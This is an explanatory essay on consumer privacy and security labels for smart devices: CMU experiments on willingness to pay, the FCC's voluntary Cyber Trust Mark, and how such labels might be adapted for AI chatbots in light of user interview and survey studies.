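In the first phase, 130 people chose between coupons for two versions of the device that differed in one respect, such as security updates. The coupon for the version without updates was always worth $35. The coupon for the version with automatic updates started at $35 and fell by $5 in each row of a table, down to $10. Somebody who prefers $15 off the secure speaker to $35 off the insecure one would pay $45 instead of $25. If V is what each speaker is worth to that person, then:

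V(secure) − V(insecure) ≥ (60 − 15) − (60 − 35) = 20

The updates are therefore worth at least $20 to them. If they switch to the insecure speaker in the next row, where the secure one is only $10 off, the updates are worth no more than $25 to them.

Participants had a reason to answer honestly because they expected to receive the coupon they had chosen in one randomly picked row. Someone who valued updates at $15 but claimed $25 could end up paying $25 extra for them, a loss of $10. The 2019 interviews had no such incentive.

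People would pay the largest premium, about $13, for a device whose cloud data the company could not link to the owner, compared with one whose data it could. They would pay over $12 more for a password instead of no access control, or for automatic updates instead of none. These estimates are too close together to rank confidently. Some features that the researchers considered more protective did not increase what people would pay. People would not pay more for multi-factor authentication than for a password, even though they thought it safer. And 32 percent preferred manual updates to automatic ones, often because they wanted control or distrusted the company.

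The second phase combined five facts on one label. Fifty people compared three speakers that differed only in their labels. One had the most protective label, one had the least protective, and one had a label with "not disclosed" on every line.

| Comparison | Average premium |
|---|---|
| Most protective label over "not disclosed" | $33.63 |
| Most protective label over least protective | $38.36 |
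| "Not disclosed" over least protective label | $22.83 |

The dollar amounts are probably higher than ordinary shoppers would pay, because every participant was already interested in buying a smart speaker and the analysis included only people who had correctly answered every question about what the label meant. The premiums are also inconsistent, since the first and third add up to far more than the second, possibly because the table of choices stopped at a premium of $45.

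The last row matters most for policy. Participants would pay about $23 more for a speaker whose maker disclosed nothing than for one whose maker disclosed poor practices. Fifteen of the 50 said they assumed the speaker with no disclosure was much like others on the market. Johnson and colleagues found something similar: people generally preferred devices with a label unless the label implied weak security. The argument about the four thermostat companies therefore fails at the step where shoppers think less of companies that disclose nothing. The worst companies can safely stay silent, even though the best still gain by publishing.

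The experiment may understate the problem because participants saw the words "not disclosed" five times, which ought to make people more suspicious than an ordinary box with no label. But it took place before any product in the US had an official label, and shoppers might start to distrust unlabeled devices once most devices around them have one. The education campaign that NIST recommended would discourage such distrust.

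### Voluntary or mandatory

In Duke Today's *Smart Devices*, Emami-Naeini said, "We recommend having a mandatory security and privacy label." In their opinion piece, she, Cranor and Agarwal also recommend moving toward mandatory labels and warn that a voluntary program could help bad manufacturers more than good ones.

The FCC considered making participation mandatory but decided against it. It argued that a new program needs willing partners and would be easier to start if nobody had to join. It admitted that keeping the program voluntary "could limit its adoption and impact," at least at first, and that small companies might stay out. But it expected consumer demand to spread the mark over time. Industry groups also wanted the program to be voluntary.

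The FCC hoped that a voluntary program would reach the market quickly, but it has not. The unfinished standard and the dispute over the Lead Administrator would have delayed a mandatory program too. The FCC would then have had to keep postponing the requirement or leave manufacturers with one they could not meet.

Cost is a better argument for keeping the program voluntary. Emami-Naeini and colleagues cite estimates for the UK government that labeling could cost a company between $4,000 and $700,000. A small thermostat company could struggle to pay an amount that a large one could easily afford. They also accept that mandatory labels might overload shoppers with information.

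The FCC's reliance on consumer demand is harder to defend. The premiums in the 180-person experiment suggest that demand exists, at least among people who read and understand a detailed label. But Chiang and colleagues cite a study by Caven and colleagues in which the Cyber Trust Mark changed the final purchase decisions only of people with some background in cybersecurity. Even if demand were strong, the companies that joined would mainly be those whose labels made their products look good.

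The experiment supports a mandatory descriptive label much more directly than a mandatory Cyber Trust Mark. Only products that meet the standard can carry the mark, so requiring it would mean banning every product that fails. A ban might be a good idea, but the experiment did not test one. Under a mandatory descriptive label, a company could still sell a thermostat with a microphone as long as the box mentioned the microphone. The rule would also have to prohibit "not disclosed" as an answer, or companies could comply and still benefit from buyers' charitable assumptions.

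## Labels for AI systems and how far the device label can be their model

Emami-Naeini wants AI tools to come with similar information. Apple's and Google's app stores already show a privacy label for each app. In The Duke Endowment's *A Conversation on Privacy, AI, and the Human Side of Technology*, she said she hoped the stores would add facts about AI: which user data a company trains its models on, how it handles that data, what the risks are and whether users have any control.

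Her reason was that people cannot "reliably compare" AI tools on privacy and security. She also wanted to inform people without giving them "more and more privacy policies that no one reads." Her outline comes from an interview and lacks the definitions and permitted values that the CMU label's specification gives manufacturers.

The existing app store privacy labels already confuse people. In *User Understandings of Technical Terms in App Privacy Labels*, Keswani, Walker and colleagues asked 46 people to explain terms from the labels and identified 34 that were widely misunderstood. New entries about AI training would need the same kind of check.

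Google awarded Emami-Naeini $60,000 in 2024 for "Designing A Usable Security and Privacy Label 'Dictionary,'" according to Duke University's *Dangerous Helpers*. The project might help with AI labels, since its title suggests shared definitions for label terms, though it does not mention AI. Google has an interest in the subject because it runs an app store and makes a chatbot. Emami-Naeini's Duke University faculty profile, *Pardis Emami-Naeini*, also lists Google as a company with which she or an immediate family member has reported outside activities. Her app store proposal would have Google disclose more, so it does not obviously favor the company.

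### What chatbot users believed

The concern about AI tools comes largely from interviews. For *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2025), Emami-Naeini and three Duke co-authors interviewed 21 US adults who used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT for mental health support at least once a month.

Seven of the 21 believed that the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the US health privacy law, protected these conversations. It generally doesn't, because it covers only certain healthcare providers and their business partners. Emami-Naeini told The Duke Endowment that a majority had this misconception, but the paper's figure is a third. Seventeen had only a vague idea of what happened to their data, and 13 never read privacy policies.

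None of the participants wanted to stop using their chatbot, which limits what a label could achieve. About half said that professional help was too expensive or otherwise out of reach, so they might keep using the chatbot even after reading that the company trains its models on their conversations. A label could still help them choose a different chatbot, change a setting or leave out identifying details. Ten participants were already trying to protect themselves, including one who asked the chatbot to treat her problems as those of a character in a book.

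Many participants also worried less about emotional disclosures than about credit card numbers, because they found it harder to picture how anyone could exploit the disclosures. Kwesi and colleagues call this "intangible vulnerability." This is a good reason to put risks on the label, as Emami-Naeini suggests, because people can learn little about what could go wrong from the words "conversations stored."

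### Proposals that followed the interviews

The 2025 paper recommends that chatbots show a warning when they detect distress, store conversations only briefly unless the user chooses otherwise, and undergo outside audits of how they handle data. In the later Duke interview, Emami-Naeini put more emphasis on telling people about privacy before a crisis, perhaps when they first use the tool. She agreed that a crisis is a bad time to ask people to think about privacy and said it "might be very harmful." The two approaches are compatible if the warning during a crisis mainly directs people to help and the privacy choices come earlier.

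She also told The Duke Endowment that companies should handle data differently in education, health and games. Her group is working with the Duke School of Medicine to study what patients need to know before they can trust medical AI. They want to design interfaces that help patients ask the right questions and help doctors explain decisions that involve AI.

Her group's two newest papers look at what users want from AI companies. For *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) audited 87 chatbot apps and found nine kinds of privacy and security controls. They then surveyed 354 people who used chatbots for emotional support. Each participant rated how four of the controls would affect their willingness to use a chatbot, how protected they felt and how helpful they expected it to be.

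Deleting conversations or whole accounts did well on all three measures. An option to keep conversations out of AI training did worst on protection, with odds of a higher rating about a quarter of those for deleting a conversation. Some participants had not considered that a company might train on their conversations until they read about the option. This resembles the device experiment in which a fast patching time alarmed people. Because the comparison is with deletion, the result does not show that the option is worse than nothing.

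Cao, Dong and colleagues interviewed 21 users for *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (2026), and 20 of them also sketched the disclosures they would like. Fourteen had chosen a tool largely because it was popular, and ten of those took popularity as a sign that it was safe. Only seven raised privacy or security as a reason for their choice before the interviewers mentioned it. The paper recommends that governments require standardized disclosures to consumers. That requirement would also apply to Google, which helped fund the study and employed one of the co-authors.

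### Washington's interest in AI nutrition labels

The Washington Times (2024) reported that two federal departments considered labels for AI in March 2024. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency published a sample label by the technology company Twilio, titled "AI Nutrition Facts," with an entry for whether a human takes part in the system's operation. The agency wrote that some labels and similar documents "should become standard industry practice."

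The Treasury Department was more tentative. Financial institutions had told it they wanted a standard description of where a model's training data came from and what would happen to the data they submitted. Treasury promised only to work with other agencies to consider whether the idea deserved further study.

Cao and colleagues write that the US has no comprehensive rule for standardized disclosures to users, and that state laws mostly concern companies' internal risk management and documentation. The European Union's AI Act requires some notices to users, such as telling them they are dealing with an AI system, but does not set a format. In March 2026, the Trump administration released a framework that would override state AI laws and rely on parents to manage children's account controls. Kwesi and colleagues object that such controls only work if people understand them, and many of their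 participants did not.

### Attributes and layers

Cao and colleagues compare AI tools with devices only briefly. They cite the Cyber Trust Mark as an example of the independent evaluation that AI tools mostly lack, and they conclude that one fixed form of disclosure is probably not enough. Emami-Naeini has not set out which parts of the device label would work for AI, so the judgments that follow are not her stated views.

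The CMU team's method for choosing attributes carries over well to AI labels, and some of the results would probably be similar. Nine participants in Cao and colleagues' study wanted to know who could access their data, much as device buyers cared about whether their data was shared or sold.

The table applies Emami-Naeini's four items to an imaginary chatbot. The entries are illustrations, not her wording.

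| What the app store label would cover | Closest entry on the device label | Possible entry for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| User data for training | Purpose of data collection | "We train our models on your conversations unless you opt out" |
| Data handling | Storage, retention, sharing and sale | "We keep deleted conversations for 30 days" |
| Risks | What the company could infer | "Your conversations could reveal your health or beliefs" |
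| User control | Access control | "You can delete conversations and turn off training" |

The first row is the hardest to adapt. Participants in the 2026 survey were unsure whether training affected only their own chatbot or everyone's. Cao and colleagues also cite research in which users often assumed that deleting data or opting out would remove what a model had already learned. An accurate label would have to explain that these steps generally do not, which is difficult in one line.

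Researchers should not choose a label's entries by popular vote alone, because the label could then leave out facts that people wrongly take for granted. In *Building Trust* (2026), a study of medical AI, 159 Michigan residents attended online sessions of five and a half hours and then divided 21 votes each among ten facts that a label could include. Privacy protection came first with 500 votes, followed by whether the tool works for all kinds of patients (439) and whether it meets safety and effectiveness standards (432). An even split would have given each fact about 334. But many participants put less weight on safety because they assumed that somebody would thoroughly evaluate the tools before doctors used them, which does not always happen.

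The device label's layered format, a summary that leads to more detail, also carries over to AI systems. In an app store, the details can be one tap away from the summary, which is easier than scanning a code on a box, though people might ignore the link as they ignored the QR codes. All 20 people who sketched designs for Cao and colleagues included fixed information such as a label, and eight also wanted something interactive, such as a chatbot that answers privacy questions. The chatbot would need checking too, since it could misstate the company's policy.

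*A Comprehensive Labeling Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)-Based Medical Devices*, a 2025 law review article, proposes a similar arrangement for medical products, with a detailed "AI Facts" label and a simpler one on the front.

The summary has to use plain language. Some participants in the 2026 survey thought "local-only processing" let them continue a conversation on another device or made the chatbot faster. Kwesi and colleagues suggest saying "Your conversations never leave your device" instead. People who open a chatbot in a web browser or use one built into a speaker would not see even a clear label in an app store, so the same information would have to appear inside the tool too.

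### A baseline and a way to test it

A baseline is harder to transfer to AI tools. The FCC program still lacks a finished standard even for cameras and thermostats, and people also disagree about what counts as AI. Treasury interviewed 42 representatives of financial, technology and data companies and found no common definition.

Part of the baseline could require chatbot companies to encrypt conversations, protect accounts and delete data on request, without defining AI. It is much less clear what minimum standard a chatbot should meet when people ask it about subjects as different as suicide, law and cooking. A seal that covered only data security might also make people more confident in the chatbot's answers, just as the shield on the smart speaker reduced concern about privacy.

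A descriptive label avoids much of this problem because it needs common definitions but no passing threshold. So the CMU label is a better model for AI tools than the Cyber Trust Mark, at least until there is an agreed standard.

The Lamarr Institute's *AI Labels* describes interviews with 16 developers, users and interested non-experts about a label modeled on the EU's energy label. Participants thought the label would make AI models easier to compare, but some misread the overall score and the term "robustness." Half doubted that the organizations issuing such labels would be objective, and nobody could name a clear authority to issue them. The researchers had designed the label they were asking about, which may have influenced the answers.

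Testing is the part of the labeling process that changes most between devices and chatbots, because most of what affects a chatbot user's privacy happens on the company's servers. An outsider can check that a deleted conversation has disappeared from the screen but can't confirm that the company has erased every copy. About a third of the participants in the 2026 survey doubted that privacy controls would work as promised, and they had no way to check.

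Auditors would therefore have to examine the company as well as the product, and they would need access to the company's storage and training systems. Some companies already publish audit reports, and Cao and colleagues cite the AI company Manus as an example. But they found no independent evaluation on the AI Nutrition Facts label.

Someone also has to act on false labels. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that food labels are a poor model here, because US nutrition labeling leaves much of the work to private companies and offers too little remedy when a label is wrong. Device labels have the same weakness in their entries on data sales, but for chatbots it affects nearly every entry.

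### Updates, many uses and comparison shopping

The CMU label states which firmware version it describes. An AI company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, so a test of the old model's answers may be a poor guide to the new one's. The label is easy to update because it isn't printed on a box. *Position* (2026) proposes an AI nutrition label that is a machine-readable file with a version number and a digital signature. Software could use such a file to detect a change and check who issued the label.

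People would still have to notice the change. Three of Cao and colleagues' participants complained that companies did not communicate new privacy practices in an easily visible way. A label should focus on commitments that can stay the same when the model is replaced, such as never selling conversations, and the tool should alert users if one of those commitments changes.

The variety of uses is harder to handle, because one person might use the same chatbot for recipes and for depression, whereas a thermostat's microphone has a limited purpose. Emami-Naeini proposes varying the protection, and nine of the 21 people in the 2025 interviews wanted chatbots to recognize mental health conversations and offer more privacy. But the company would then have to classify conversations as being about mental health, and that classification is itself sensitive information. Storing every conversation only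 briefly would avoid this, though the chatbot would lose the memory that many users value. The 2026 survey found no significant difference between anxiety, depression and relationship problems. These are all emotional uses, however, and the survey did not compare them with schoolwork or games, so it does not settle whether protection should vary by use.

Comparison shopping could work better for chatbots than for cameras because someone who disliked a chatbot's label could switch without throwing away a $60 device. Many chatbots have free versions, and 29 percent of the people in the 2026 survey used more than one for emotional support. But if people take popularity as evidence of safety, a well-known company has little to lose by disclosing nothing. As with devices, that is a reason to make the entries mandatory, and app stores could impose that requirement themselves.

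Patients may not shop for medical AI at all, because the hospital usually chooses the tool. A label could still help patients question a doctor or object to the tool's use, but hospitals would do most of the comparing, and they need more technical detail than patients do.

The studies of AI labels and controls have so far relied on interviews, group discussions, sketches and imagined situations. None had people choose between labeled AI tools with their own money or data at stake, so the evidence that labels would change those choices is weaker than it is for devices.
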